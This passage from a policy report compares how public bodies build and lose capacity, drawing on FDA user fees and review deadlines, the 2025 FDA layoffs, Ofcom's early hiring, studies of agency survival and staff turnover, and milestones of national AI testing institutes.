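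The FDA pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the FDA had missed many too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. With the corrected data, the rates were 15% of the 88 drugs approved soon before deadlines (about 13 drugs) and 5% of the 226 others (about 11). The difference is large, but reclassifying a few drugs would change it noticeably.

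A longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), found that FDA decisions cluster just before deadlines, and that drugs approved then have higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. The researchers suspect that the rush cuts short the last discussions about a drug's label and how to manage its risks. They suggest that an agency might accept this because a missed deadline is easy to see and may quickly lead to a budget cut, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and takes years to appear.

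In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 study contained clear errors and left out obvious factors that could explain its results. After cleaning the data and including those factors, they found no robust or statistically significant link between the time limits and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer. But the objection is serious, because a drug with worrying side effects takes longer to review and so is more likely to reach the deadline, and it may cause safety problems later no matter when the FDA approves it.

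Overall withdrawal rates do not settle the dispute. Of the 193 drugs with new ingredients that the FDA approved in the eight years before the act, six later left the market for safety reasons. Of the 259 approved in the next eight years, nine did, one more than if the rate had stayed the same. GAO also split the years into shorter periods and found that the rate rose from 1.56% to 5.34% after the 1997 renewal, but those percentages are based on even fewer withdrawals.

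There is fairly strong evidence that deadlines change when the FDA decides, and suggestive evidence that they make its decisions worse. Faster approval also helps patients who need a good drug, so even a real loss of safety might be worth accepting. Any harm would come mainly from the deadlines rather than the industry fees, and a government could just as easily set deadlines for a regulator funded by taxpayers. The 2002 renewal let the FDA spend fees on monitoring new drugs after approval, with about $71 million and 100 additional staff over five years.

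### The 2025 cuts

On 1 April 2025 the US health department, which includes the FDA, began dismissing about 3,500 FDA employees. The dismissals were part of a planned cut of about 10,000 posts across the department, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Thousands of FDA staff fired in latest RIF*. Officials said the cuts would spare reviewers and inspectors. Skadden's *Mass Layoffs at FDA Could Have the Greatest Impact on Products* (2025) lists some of those dismissed, including the staff who write guidance and the project managers who keep companies informed about reviews.

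Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that the cuts could not affect staff paid from fees and would fall mainly on areas such as policy and communications. He may have overstated the protection. The fee act limits what the FDA can spend the money on, but it gives reviewers no special right to keep their jobs. *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs* (Gaffney, 2025) reports that the dismissals also included many of the people who negotiate the fees with the industry. The FDA soon rehired negotiators, according to BioSpace's *FDA Rehires User Fee Negotiators After Mass Employee Layoffs*.

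Officials also feared that the layoffs would take public spending below the legal minimum. One told Axios (*FDA cuts threaten medical product review programs*, 2025) that the FDA could not reach the minimum "unless there's some extraordinary measures or numbers are made up". FDA lawyers had advised that if spending fell short, it would be unlawful to continue the work or use leftover fees. Gaffney warned that the FDA could lose billions of dollars and have to furlough thousands more staff.

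This did not happen for prescription drugs. The FDA finished the fiscal year 39% above the minimum for its own review spending. It collected $1.46 billion in drug fees and spent $1.36 billion. Fee-funded payroll rose by almost 6%, as Gingery (2026) also noted in *US FDA Layoffs Did Not Curtail Some PDUFA Spending*. Part of that rise was ordinary pay growth. The staff who left in April had also been on the payroll for half the fiscal year, so the full effect of the cuts would appear only in 2026.

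Review work slowed only slightly, if at all. According to preliminary figures in the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency was meeting eight of its ten main review deadlines for fiscal 2025, after meeting all ten the year before. But a drug review can take most of a year, and much of the 2025 work began before the cuts. Experienced reviewers may also leave later. Gibson Dunn's *FDA's User Fee Programs at a Crossroads* mentions reports that some reviewers were looking for other jobs, even though the cuts had not targeted them.

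The FDA's unspent fees suggest that funding alone does not ensure a regulator can hire. The agency carried $414 million of drug fees into the next year, up from $297 million, while its fee-funded operating expenses fell by about a third. It had money for four new reviewer posts in its main drug center to handle growing workloads, but had filled only one by the end of September. A hiring freeze covered most of the federal government for much of that year.

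How well fees protect an agency probably depends on why a president wants it smaller. Dismissing reviewers paid from fees saves taxpayers almost nothing, because the government cannot legally spend that money on anything else. It would also anger drug companies that have paid for quick answers. A president who wants to save money therefore has good reasons to cut elsewhere. The administration's request for fiscal 2026 would have cut the FDA's public money from $3.6 billion to $3.2 billion and raised $3.6 billion from fees (Mezher, 2025, *FDA proposes FY 2026 budget; Makary offers details on staff attrition*). The spending minimums push such cuts toward the same unprotected work as in the 1990s. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reports that agency sources expected the House's 2026 spending bill to have the same effect.

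The same fees offer much less protection if a president wants weaker oversight, because the president can still choose the FDA's leaders, freeze hiring and dismiss the staff who write its rules. Fee income would not have prevented the US center's changes of director or the limits on what it could publish.

### How Ofcom hired before the law passed

Ofcom already regulated broadcasting, telecoms and post when the UK government decided to make internet companies protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. It had almost 960 staff, its own offices and IT, and some experience with online video, so ministers did not have to create a new regulator.

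| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | The government says it is "minded to" choose Ofcom |
| December 2020 | Ministers confirm the choice, and the Treasury provides money |
| March 2022 | The Online Safety Bill enters Parliament |
| March 2023 | Ofcom has 346 online safety staff |
| October 2023 | The bill becomes law |
| March 2025 | The first duties, on illegal content, become enforceable |
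| October 2025 | Ofcom issues its first fine under the act |

The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, records in *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023) that Ofcom reached 346 staff about 27 months after the Treasury first provided money. Hiring early let Ofcom do much of its preparation while Parliament debated the bill. If it had waited for the act to pass and then hired at the same pace, it would have reached 346 staff in January 2026, ten months after the first duties became enforceable.

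Most of these people had different skills from the testers at an AI institute. From 2021 to 2022, 44% of new hires went into corporate roles, and many of the rest worked on policy. Ofcom also hired specialists in machine learning, data and content moderation, some from Google and Meta and others from child-protection charities and the police. It planned to retrain some policy staff as supervisors once the rules took effect.

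Starting early had drawbacks. Ministers kept changing the bill while Ofcom prepared for it, adding fraudulent advertising and pornography sites and removing duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults. Ofcom avoided wasting work on the removed duties by starting its research with illegal content and child safety, which were likely to stay in the bill. By early 2023 it thought it needed more than 450 staff, about 100 more than its 2020 estimate, partly because of the additions. It also worried that some recruits would lose interest or leave if the law took too long.

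The delays did give Ofcom more time to build five new IT systems. Ofcom had been regulating video-sharing platforms under a smaller set of rules since 2020, and had learned that it needed people to deal with companies regularly. It therefore created a supervision team for the 20 or so largest and riskiest services.

Companies did not have to obey the first rules until 17 months after the act passed, because Ofcom first had to consult on detailed codes. The Audit Office counted more than 40 documents that Ofcom would have to produce. Ofcom's first fine was £20,000, against the message board 4chan for ignoring requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in an American court. In December 2025 Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks. The Audit Office had warned in 2023 that most regulated services have no corporate or economic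 presence in the UK and that enforcement against them could be difficult. Starting early gave Ofcom the staff to send demands, but no power over companies' bank accounts abroad.

### How the fees repay the cost

Ofcom could not charge internet companies until Parliament gave it the power. The government let it pay for its preparations with money from radio spectrum licenses, which Ofcom would otherwise have handed to the Treasury. Taxpayers were in effect lending the money, and would have lost it if Parliament had rejected the bill.

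| Financial year | Online safety costs |
|---|---|
| 2020 to 2021 | £2.7 million |
| 2021 to 2022 | £14.7 million |
| 2022 to 2023 | £38.2 million |
| 2023 to 2024 | £47 million (estimate) |
| 2024 to 2025 | £66 million (provisional estimate) |
| Total | About £169 million |

Ofcom had therefore spent about £56 million by March 2023, seven months before the Online Safety Act became law. The original plan was to start charging companies in the 2024 to 2025 financial year, but delays to the bill pushed the first fees back to 2026 to 2027. These fees cover the yearly cost of regulation, and the act lets Ofcom charge extra to recover what it spent on preparation. Recovering £169 million over four years, for example, would add about £42 million a year to companies' bills. A minister confirmed in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* that the scheme is meant to eventually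 cost the Treasury nothing.

Only companies with at least £250 million a year in relevant worldwide revenue have to pay fees, and those with less than £10 million from the UK are exempt. A fairly small number of large firms will therefore fund the regulation of more than 100,000 services. Fines go to the Treasury, so Ofcom cannot increase its budget by fining more companies.

This record is poor evidence that fees themselves build a regulator's capacity. Ofcom built its team with public money, under spending limits that ministers had to agree, and in the spring of 2023 it still did not know its budget for 2024 to 2025. But the prospect of repayment from fees probably made it much easier for the Treasury to approve a large team so early. The team also kept its political support under four prime ministers, from Boris Johnson to Keir Starmer, and when responsibility moved between departments.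 Unlike the UK AI institute, it was preparing for a law that both main parties wanted.

### Does the payer control the regulator?

Critics said the 1992 act made the FDA too dependent on drug companies and created a dangerous conflict of interest, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports. The complaint has returned at every renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008).

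Drug companies are more likely to influence the FDA through the negotiations held every five years, when the agency and the industry agree on what the fees will pay for, than by using the fees to buy approvals. A company pays its application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The FDA also sets its fees to reach a total fixed by formula, so approving more drugs lets it spread that total over more products but doesn't raise more money. In the negotiations, drug companies ask for speed and frequent meetings. The 1997 renewal added deadlines for answering companies' meeting requests, and by 2001 the FDA was holding more than 1,300 meetings a year under those deadlines. Reviewers estimated that a single comprehensive meeting could take between 125 and 545 hours of staff time.

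Several safeguards limit this dependence. The public spending minimum keeps taxpayers as a second source of income. The FDA must publish its finances and performance every year and hear from patients and consumers before each renewal. It keeps a reserve, normally 10 to 14 weeks of spending, so a drop in applications does not force immediate layoffs. Most of the fee income comes from annual charges on existing products, which vary less than the number of new applications.

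These safeguards have not removed the objection. When fees pay for three-quarters of drug review, the FDA cannot easily walk away from a negotiation, and companies know it. But an agency funded by appropriations is also open to influence, because the firms it regulates can lobby the politicians who control its budget, with or without public support. The 2003 finding that the source of money made little difference to review times is somewhat reassuring, though it does not show whether the FDA became too friendly in other ways. For anyone still worried about influence, Mark Fendrick, one of the study's senior researchers, suggested hiring more reviewers and paying them from other sources.

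### What an AI regulator could copy

Ofcom's loan is the most useful part of its example to copy. A government that has decided to regulate frontier models could pay for staff immediately and recover the money after the law passes. Britain still has no bill for such a law, so its Treasury would take a larger risk than it did with Ofcom. It could reduce that risk by hiring people whose work is useful without new powers, as the work of the UK institute's testers already is. The EU AI Office, which gained its powers before it had enough staff, might also have benefited from early funding for staff.

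An annual levy on large AI developers would work better than a fee for each test. Where testing is voluntary, a fee per test gives companies a reason to submit fewer models. With a levy based on revenue or training compute, a company would pay the same amount whether or not it cooperated. The amounts would be tiny for these firms. If six companies shared the $84 million that IFP thinks a fully equipped US center would need, each would pay $14 million a year.

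An AI regulator would differ from a drug regulator mainly in having few payers. The FDA collects from many companies, and few could hurt it by leaving the market. With six equal payers, one refusal would cost an AI regulator almost nine weeks of income a year. A reserve like the FDA's could cover that for a year, but two refusals would cost more than 17 weeks and exhaust it. An AI regulator should therefore hold a larger reserve, perhaps a full year's spending, and the law should make unpaid fees a debt the government can collect. Six companies could also agree on a common position much more easily than a whole industry could. Parliament or Congress could limit their influence by writing the levy formula into law and letting the regulator choose its own tests.

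Copying the public spending minimum is a good idea only if the starting level is high enough. The FDA's minimum was based on spending for a program with more than a thousand reviewers. A minimum based on the US center's $10 million appropriation would protect a few dozen jobs and let Congress meet its obligation without providing more.

Review deadlines need the most caution. Companies would want them because a delay of even a few weeks can let a rival overtake a developer. A ten-month review would delay many models until they were no longer at the frontier, but a regulator with only ten days might run out of time and approve a dangerous model. A law could let the regulator pause the deadline when it finds a serious problem, and require it to keep testing after release. The law could also require evaluations of the regulator to count the dangers it missed as well as the deadlines it met.

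## What studies of many agencies show about survival, turnover and hiring

The Office of Technology Assessment, the FDA and Ofcom are too few to show what usually happens to public bodies. Political scientists have followed hundreds of US agencies from creation to closure, and millions of federal employees from one president to the next. Over half of the agencies created after 1945 had ended by 1997, and agencies were more likely to end when the other party took power. But ordinary staff mostly kept their jobs when the presidency changed hands.

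### From 15% to 59%

In his 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman checked how many of 175 US agencies that existed in 1923 were still there in 1973. Only 27, or 15%, had disappeared. He counted an agency as surviving if it had remained a separate organization, even with a new name or new duties.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that this sample favored survivors because it left out every agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973. It also covered only the executive departments, where agencies may be safer than elsewhere. Lewis listed 426 US agencies that began between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by 1997. Lewis's article gives the share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

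The two studies also used different definitions. Lewis relied on the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of abolished bodies. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if many of its staff carried on working. Agencies that had only changed their names or moved whole into another department did not count as ended.

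In the mid-1990s, Congress closed the Bureau of Mines, and more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs within three months. The National Biological Service lost its independence in the same period, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. Each counts as one ending, although closing the Bureau of Mines destroyed far more expertise. Lewis's 59% therefore overstates how often the government loses capacity, and Kaufman's 15% probably understates it. Neither method would record an ending for the US center, which has changed its name twice but stayed in the same place with similar work.

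The *Manual* also omits small units. The technology team 18F, which had about 90 staff, was probably too small to appear in it. Most AI institutes are no larger, so they may be easier to close than the agencies in these studies.

*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) studied 63 bodies that the US government created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term. It counted every merger or split as an ending. Just over half lasted 12 years or less, and 16 still existed in 2007.

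| Study | Agencies | Followed until | Share that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 that existed in 1923 | 1973 | 15% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 that began from 1933 to 1936 | 2007 | 75% |
| Lewis | 426 that began from 1946 to 1997 | 1997 | 59% |

### What raises the risk of closure

These shares cover different lengths of time, so comparing them directly can mislead. Researchers instead use a hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency closes in a given year if it was open when the year began. Suppose a government opens 100 agencies, closes 10 in the first year and closes 9 in the second. The hazard rate is 10% in both years, because only 90 agencies were still open when the second year began. If the rate stayed at 10%, about 35 agencies would remain after ten years, compared with about 60 if it were 5% throughout.

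Lewis estimated that the hazard rate was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when the parties shared power. The rate more than tripled when one party had created an agency while in full control and the other party then won full control.

Agencies with a basis in statute closed at about half the rate of those that a president or department had created alone. In the example above, halving the rate from 10% to 5% leaves 25 more agencies open after ten years. Boin and colleagues found a similar pattern among the New Deal bodies. Those that Congress created by law lasted 37 years on average, while those based on an executive or departmental order lasted less than nine. But the second group had only eight bodies, and some may have closed because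 they had dealt with the emergency they were created for.

Democrats created the New Deal agencies, and 83% of the closures happened while Democrats held the presidency and Congress. This also weakens the idea that agencies close mainly because their opponents win elections. Governments close agencies they created themselves, too, when a crisis ends or a war changes their priorities.

By Lewis's measures, the US center was at high risk in 2025. It had not been established by statute, and a president from the other party had taken office with his own party controlling Congress. The center survived, but this is weak evidence that the estimates are right or wrong, since most agencies survive even a high-risk year.

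### The risk at different ages

Many scholars assumed that agencies become less likely to be abolished every year they survive, because they build alliances with the groups they serve. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) tested this on 398 of the agencies in Lewis's data, after removing those meant to be temporary.

They instead expected the risk of closure to start low, rise as politicians gathered evidence, and fall once the worst agencies had gone. Politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare events, such as a scandal or a disaster. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so they wait until they have seen enough failures to justify it. In the data, the risk peaked about five years after an agency began.

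The year in which the risk of closure peaks is uncertain. In the analysis that assumed least about the shape of the curve, the odds of closure in the fifth year were about twice those in the first, but the difference was barely significant even at the weak 10% level. The estimates for the 18th and 19th years were about as high as for the fifth, and other versions of the analysis put the peak anywhere from five to 12 years. There is fairly good evidence that the risk does not simply fall from the first day, but much weaker evidence that it falls steadily after the fifth year.

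If the AI institutes follow this pattern, their first three years have been among their safest, so surviving those years is not strong evidence that they will last. The UK institute and the US center will both be five years old in November 2028, the month of the next US presidential election.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to close when the government had a large deficit. Closing an agency costs money at first, because the government has to pay departing staff and often has to win over the agency's defenders with spending elsewhere. The hazard rate of closure was also more than 60% higher under unified government. The Office of Technology Assessment closed despite a deficit and divided government, but it was cheap to close, and it served Congress, so the president had little reason to fight for it.

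### Programs inside agencies

An agency can survive while Congress cuts the work that made it useful. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, therefore followed domestic programs instead of agencies. They found that Congress often ended or restructured federal programs set up between 1971 and 2003, and substantially changed their funding. Congress was most likely to do this when its party makeup differed greatly from that of the Congress that had enacted the program.

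This may be the better comparison for the US center, which Congress or a commerce secretary could shrink to almost nothing without closing NIST.

The evidence from Britain is thinner but supports the same conclusion. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, and agencies that met their performance targets were no less likely to be closed than those that missed them. Becoming very good at its work may therefore not make a testing body much harder to close.

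### Who leaves when the president changes

An agency's skill depends on its people, who can leave even when nobody threatens the agency itself. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021) asked whether elections drive out career staff, who are supposed to serve presidents of either party. The working-paper version, last revised in 2019, used records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011. It excluded political appointees, who nearly all leave with their president. It compared departures in a president's first year with those in other years, adjusting for age, education, local unemployment, occupation and agency.

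| Group | Average share leaving each year | Change in a president's first year |
|---|---|---|
| Senior executives | 8.0% | Up 1.6 percentage points |
| Supervisors | 5.5% | Up 0.2 points |
| Senior grades below executive level | 4.4% | No increase found |
| All employees | 6.2% | No increase found |

Departures among senior executives rise about 21% above the usual rate, or by roughly 110 across the government. Turnover was also somewhat higher in agencies whose missions clashed with the president's views, such as liberal agencies under a Republican. In some agencies, political factors together raised departures among senior executives by an estimated 31% over a president's first three years.

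In *Executive Control and Turnover in the Senior Executive Service*, Doherty, Lewis and Limbocker also had data on individuals' views. They matched 821 senior executives' answers to a 2014 survey with later personnel records, which covered the change from President Obama to President Trump. By July 2017, 285 of the executives (35%) had left.

| Period | Departures | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
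| March 2015 to August 2016 | 133 | 7 |
| September to November 2016 | 77 | 26 |
| December 2016 to July 2017 | 75 | 9 |

Liberal executives were more likely than conservative ones to leave after the election, although their views had made no measurable difference in the two years before it. That contrast is good evidence that the new president influenced who left. There was only suggestive evidence that executives with more power over policy were more likely to leave.

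The spike in autumn 2016 is harder to interpret. Much of that period came before the vote, when few executives could have known that Trump would win. The official records also ended in September 2016, and the commercial directory used after that could have bunched some departures together. Half of the executives were already eligible to retire, so many would have left soon whoever won.

In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu linked federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found no political cycles in the civil service. This can be reconciled with the apparently opposite conclusion of Bolton and colleagues, who also found little effect on the workforce as a whole. Senior executives are such a small part of that workforce that their departures would barely change the total.

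These findings mean that an AI testing body is more likely to lose its director than its engineers after an ordinary election. The US center partly fits this pattern, since it kept its head of AI safety through several changes of director. But the studies cover a period when new presidents mostly left the civil service in place.

### The departures of 2025

Besides replacing managers, the second Trump administration dismissed probationary staff and offered employees several months of pay to resign, which about 154,000 accepted. In November 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, put departures for the year at about 317,000 and new hires at about 68,000.

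The government had about 2.4 million civilian employees when the year began, so roughly 13% left. That is about twice the 6.2% average that Bolton and colleagues found, although their data left out the Defense Department. The government hired only about one person for every five who left. A study that stopped in 2019 would not have predicted losses on this scale, so the older estimates are useful for ordinary changes of president but a poor guide to a deliberate effort to shrink the workforce.

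The total does not show how much technical skill the government lost, but there is reason to expect that experts were overrepresented among the volunteers. In a survey of federal executives from 2007 and 2008, those with good prospects elsewhere were more likely to plan to leave, while those with knowledge useful only in their own agency were more likely to stay. Someone who can test frontier models could work for an AI company, whereas a specialist in farm subsidy rules has few options outside the agency. An offer of paid resignation is therefore most attractive to the people an AI institute would find hardest to replace.

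### Quit rates and hiring times

Even in normal years, technical staff can leave at a much higher rate than the federal average, as the FDA's statisticians did around 2000. These losses do less harm when an agency can replace people quickly.

According to the Office of Personnel Management, US federal agencies took about 100 days on average to hire someone in 2023, against a target of 80. Jobs that need a high-level security clearance can take several months longer. In Britain, finding people to hire may be a bigger problem than slow hiring. The Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the civil service had failed to fill about half of the digital and data posts it advertised in 2024.

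A rough calculation suggests that slow hiring does limited harm to an established team. Suppose a center with 40 staff loses 14% of them a year, the rate among those statisticians, and so has to replace about six people. If each post stays empty for 100 days, one or two posts are vacant at any time, on average. If half of all recruitment rounds fail and have to be repeated, the average rises to about three, which still leaves more than 90% of the team in place.

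In the earlier staffing model, a hiring freeze does far more damage than slow hiring. Slow hiring matters more to a new body than to an established one, because the new one has to fill every post before it can work at full strength. A new institute can avoid some of the delay by borrowing staff, as South Korea's did from its host laboratory, or by using special hiring powers.

These averages cover all kinds of government work. A recruiter can fill an ordinary post in 100 days because many people are qualified for it, but the EU AI Office took about 19 months to appoint its lead scientific adviser. Faster hiring would also not narrow the pay gap with AI companies.

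### Agencies that survive without their experts

The survival studies treat an agency as either open or closed. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledged that politicians can also leave an agency "effectively dead" by cutting its budget, but they did not count such cases, arguing that they were rare and often came shortly before a formal closure. That may have been true of the agencies they studied, but at a testing center with a few dozen staff, losing ten engineers could end a whole line of work without changing anything in an official directory.

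Personnel records come closer to measuring expertise, since they include each employee's education, occupation and length of service. But they would not distinguish a computer scientist who can design a hard test for a frontier model from one who has never tried. Bolton and colleagues also had no data on the Defense Department or on classified roles, so their results do not cover turnover at the National Security Agency, which gained a central role in American AI testing in June 2026.

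Staff who stay may also do worse work. Spenkuch and colleagues used party registration to compare the same procurement officers under presidents of their own party and of the opposing party. Under an opposing president, the contracts an officer managed ran further over budget, by about 8% of the average overrun. The researchers suspect lower morale is the cause. The effect is modest, and buying supplies is very different from testing AI, but this kind of decline would not appear in counts of closures or departures.

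## How long each part of capacity took, compared across the cases

Britain and the United States each had technical staff within about five months of deciding to test AI models, and each tested an unreleased model within a year. Neither has yet given its testers legal power over AI companies. The EU AI Office has had such power since August 2026 but has not announced any evaluations. A government can find money and its first few specialists within months of a political decision, but binding powers and a full team of skilled testers have usually taken years.

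### The milestones side by side

The figures are months from each body's starting date. "None after 43" means the body had not reached the milestone 43 months after that date.

| Body and starting date | First technical hire | First evaluation | First test before release | First binding power | First use of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, April 2023 | 5 or fewer | 10 or fewer | About 10 | None after 43 | None |
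| US center, November 2023 | About 5 | Under 12 | Under 12 | None after 37 | None |
| EU AI Office, August 2024 | Unknown | None announced after 28 | None announced after 28 | 24 | Under 25 |
| Japan's institute, December 2023 | Unknown | None of its own after 28 | None known | None after 35 | None |
| South Korea's institute, November 2024 | 0 (borrowed staff) | 21 or fewer | None after 21 | 14 (held by the science ministry) | None known |
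| Australia's institute, November 2025 | Unknown | None published after 9 | Unknown | None after 12 | None |
| Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), October 1972 | 15 | 22 (a written assessment) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Ofcom's online safety work, December 2020 | Unknown | Not applicable | Not applicable | 51 or fewer | 58 or fewer |

The table omits the FDA because the agency already had reviewers and legal powers when it began charging fees in 1992. It also omits the other Asian, Canadian and French institutes because too few of their dates are confirmed.

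Some starting dates make a body look faster than it was. South Korea's count begins at the institute's launch, although preparations must have started earlier. The EU's count begins when the AI Act entered into force, but the Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, so more than five years passed between the proposal and the power to enforce it.

OTA took 15 months to get its first staff, about three times as long as the UK institute, but it had no money for 13 of those months. A new body that seems slow to grow may therefore have spent much of that time waiting for funds.

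### Staff, compute, access and skill

Hiring the first few technical staff was usually the fastest part, while building a full team took much longer. The UK institute took about three years to reach 100 technical staff, adding fewer than three a month. Ofcom added about 13 people a month over 27 months, but most of them worked in policy or corporate roles, for which far more people have the right skills. Special hiring rules can help governments recruit scarce specialists. Wallich told GovInsider that the UK institute piloted "Class Approvals", which shorten hiring but keep the usual interview and oversight standards.

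Compute is the hardest part of capacity to put a date on, because governments rarely announce when a testing team first gets time on a machine. Britain's institute shares national machines with other researchers, and Japan's institute had no dedicated system for testing.

Companies can also supply computing power, which is quick but makes the recipient depend on them. In its October 2026 package, HM Treasury announced a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from the UK institute, that will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits are a reasonable way to equip a lab that uses AI to detect disease, but they would be a poor way to equip a body that tests the companies' models, because a company could stop them after an unwelcome finding.

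Access came within a year where companies agreed to it, but it can disappear much faster. By Kelly's count, Anthropic declined to submit a model to the UK institute for the second time in a month when the White House asked companies to hold back their models in September 2026. Companies were affected as well as foreign governments. In July, the Trump administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

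Legal authority was the slowest to arrive in almost every case, mainly for political reasons.

There is no clear date when an institution becomes skilled. The UK institute became much faster at publishing findings within two years, while OTA needed at least five to earn a good reputation. According to Uuk, the EU AI Office follows the field closely enough to have briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum in November on model capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, though such a briefing can rely entirely on other people's tests.

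### What a technical employee costs

| Body | Annual money | People counted | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £66 million | About 100 technical staff | About $890,000 |
| UK institute | £66 million | About 250 staff in total | About $355,000 |
| US center | About $15 million | About 33, if it has a third of Britain's technical staff | About $450,000 |
| Japan's institute, before its 2025 increase | ¥380 million | 31 staff in total | About $80,000 |
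| FDA drug review, fiscal 2025 | $1.76 billion | 5,153 full-time equivalents | About $340,000 |
| OTA, fiscal 1995 | $22 million | 143 permanent staff | About $154,000 |

These comparisons are rough. The British headcounts come from different months than the budget, and Japan's figure is low partly because other ministries paid some of the staff. The EU AI Office is left out because its published funding does not cover a clear period or separate testers from other staff.

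Prices have more than doubled since 1995, so OTA's cost per person would be a little over $300,000 today. That is close to the FDA's figure, the UK institute's cost per employee of any kind, and IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee at the US center. Public bodies of experts therefore seem to cost about a third of a million dollars per person a year, even when their work is very different.

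Britain's institute has about twice as much money per technical employee as the US center. Some of the difference pays for policy and operations staff, and some for compute and grants to outside researchers. If the US center doubled its technical staff without more money, each technical employee would have half as much of everything else.

### Skill first or law first

Britain's approach worked better in April 2026. The UK institute could examine Mythos, while the EU's powers would not take effect for another four months and its office had no record of useful tests that might have encouraged a developer to offer access voluntarily.

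By September the EU's approach looked better, because the AI Office could require answers and the UK institute could only request them. Voluntary cooperation in the UK had lasted about 31 months from the institute's first known pre-release tests, long enough to pass a law if ministers had wanted one.

The EU's advantage is smaller than its powers suggest. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says the Commission can evaluate models before release, but lawyers dispute how far the Act covers models not yet on the market. The office also needs to know when something has gone wrong, and Parliament's negotiator, Brando Benifei, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post, as the Chinese business newspaper Yicai reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

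The law did not make national governments ready either. Yicai reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance, though the deadline was August 2025.

Britain and the EU differ in more than the order of hiring and legislation. Commission hiring rules exclude most of the world's specialists, so the EU AI Office would probably have hired slowly even if the law had come later. South Korea shows that having both staff and a law does not guarantee early access.

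Ofcom avoided the worst of both problems by having most of the staff it needed two years before the first duties on companies became enforceable. For AI, hiring testers first seems better because they can produce useful warnings without legal power. The risk is that their success convinces ministers that a law is unnecessary, which would make hiring them first a mistake.

### Testing the rival predictions

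Capacity depends on more than an institute's age. Japan's institute is older than South Korea's but has done far less testing. The UK institute has about three times the staff of the US center. Its budget, which is almost six times as large, explains this much better than its seven-month head start.

Money does not fully explain how capacity grew, though. The US center has received the same $10 million appropriation for three years, yet its tests have become much harder. OTA became much better regarded after 1977 without adding permanent staff. Both seem to have built up skill while their funding held, although British testers shared the US center's work.

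Older bodies usually oversee simpler technology, which also makes them hard to compare with new ones. Rost rates the FDA's regime for AI medical devices as strong on accountability. By early 2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,250 such devices, but most were narrow systems whose performance reviewers could still assess, and none used generative AI. Rost acknowledges that six cases cannot separate the effect of a mature institution from that of an easier task. The FDA's good record is therefore weak evidence that an AI institute will reach the same standard at the same age.

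### Elections, decisions at the top and changes of leader

Several bodies kept growing after a change of government. The UK institute grew under three prime ministers, and Ofcom's online safety team grew under four. In September 2026, two months after Andy Burnham took office, Jade Leung, one of the UK institute's senior people, became its vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

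Funding usually jumped after a decision by a country's leaders. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 before it had a team, and another £120 million in 2026. Japan raised its institute's funding about 23-fold in one supplementary budget, but the institute's staff barely grew in the next few months because hiring takes longer than approving a budget.

The clearest losses also followed changes of leadership. A new congressional majority closed OTA within nine months of taking office, and the Trump administration began dismissing probationary staff within weeks. However, the limits on what the US center could publish came more than a year into the same presidency, after White House officials had become involved in running the center, so watching only for elections would miss that loss.

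| Event | Money | Staff | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, 1995 | Lost | Lost | Lost with the office | New reports ended |
| US center, 2025 to 2026 | Kept | Some lost, number unknown | Reduced | Restricted |
| FDA, 2025 | Drug fees kept | About 3,500 dismissed across the agency | Unclear | Drug-review reports continued |
| UK institute, September 2026 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

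Only OTA lost all its capacity at once. The UK institute briefly lost its early access to American models, which the table does not include. The US center's appropriation alone does not show what happened to it.

Money and staff are easy to count, so legislators tend to notice when either falls. A loss of independence is harder to spot because the same people may keep publishing under the same name. Restrictions on publication make it harder still, since outsiders can no longer check whether the work has become worse or more timid.

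### Whether capacity keeps pace with AI

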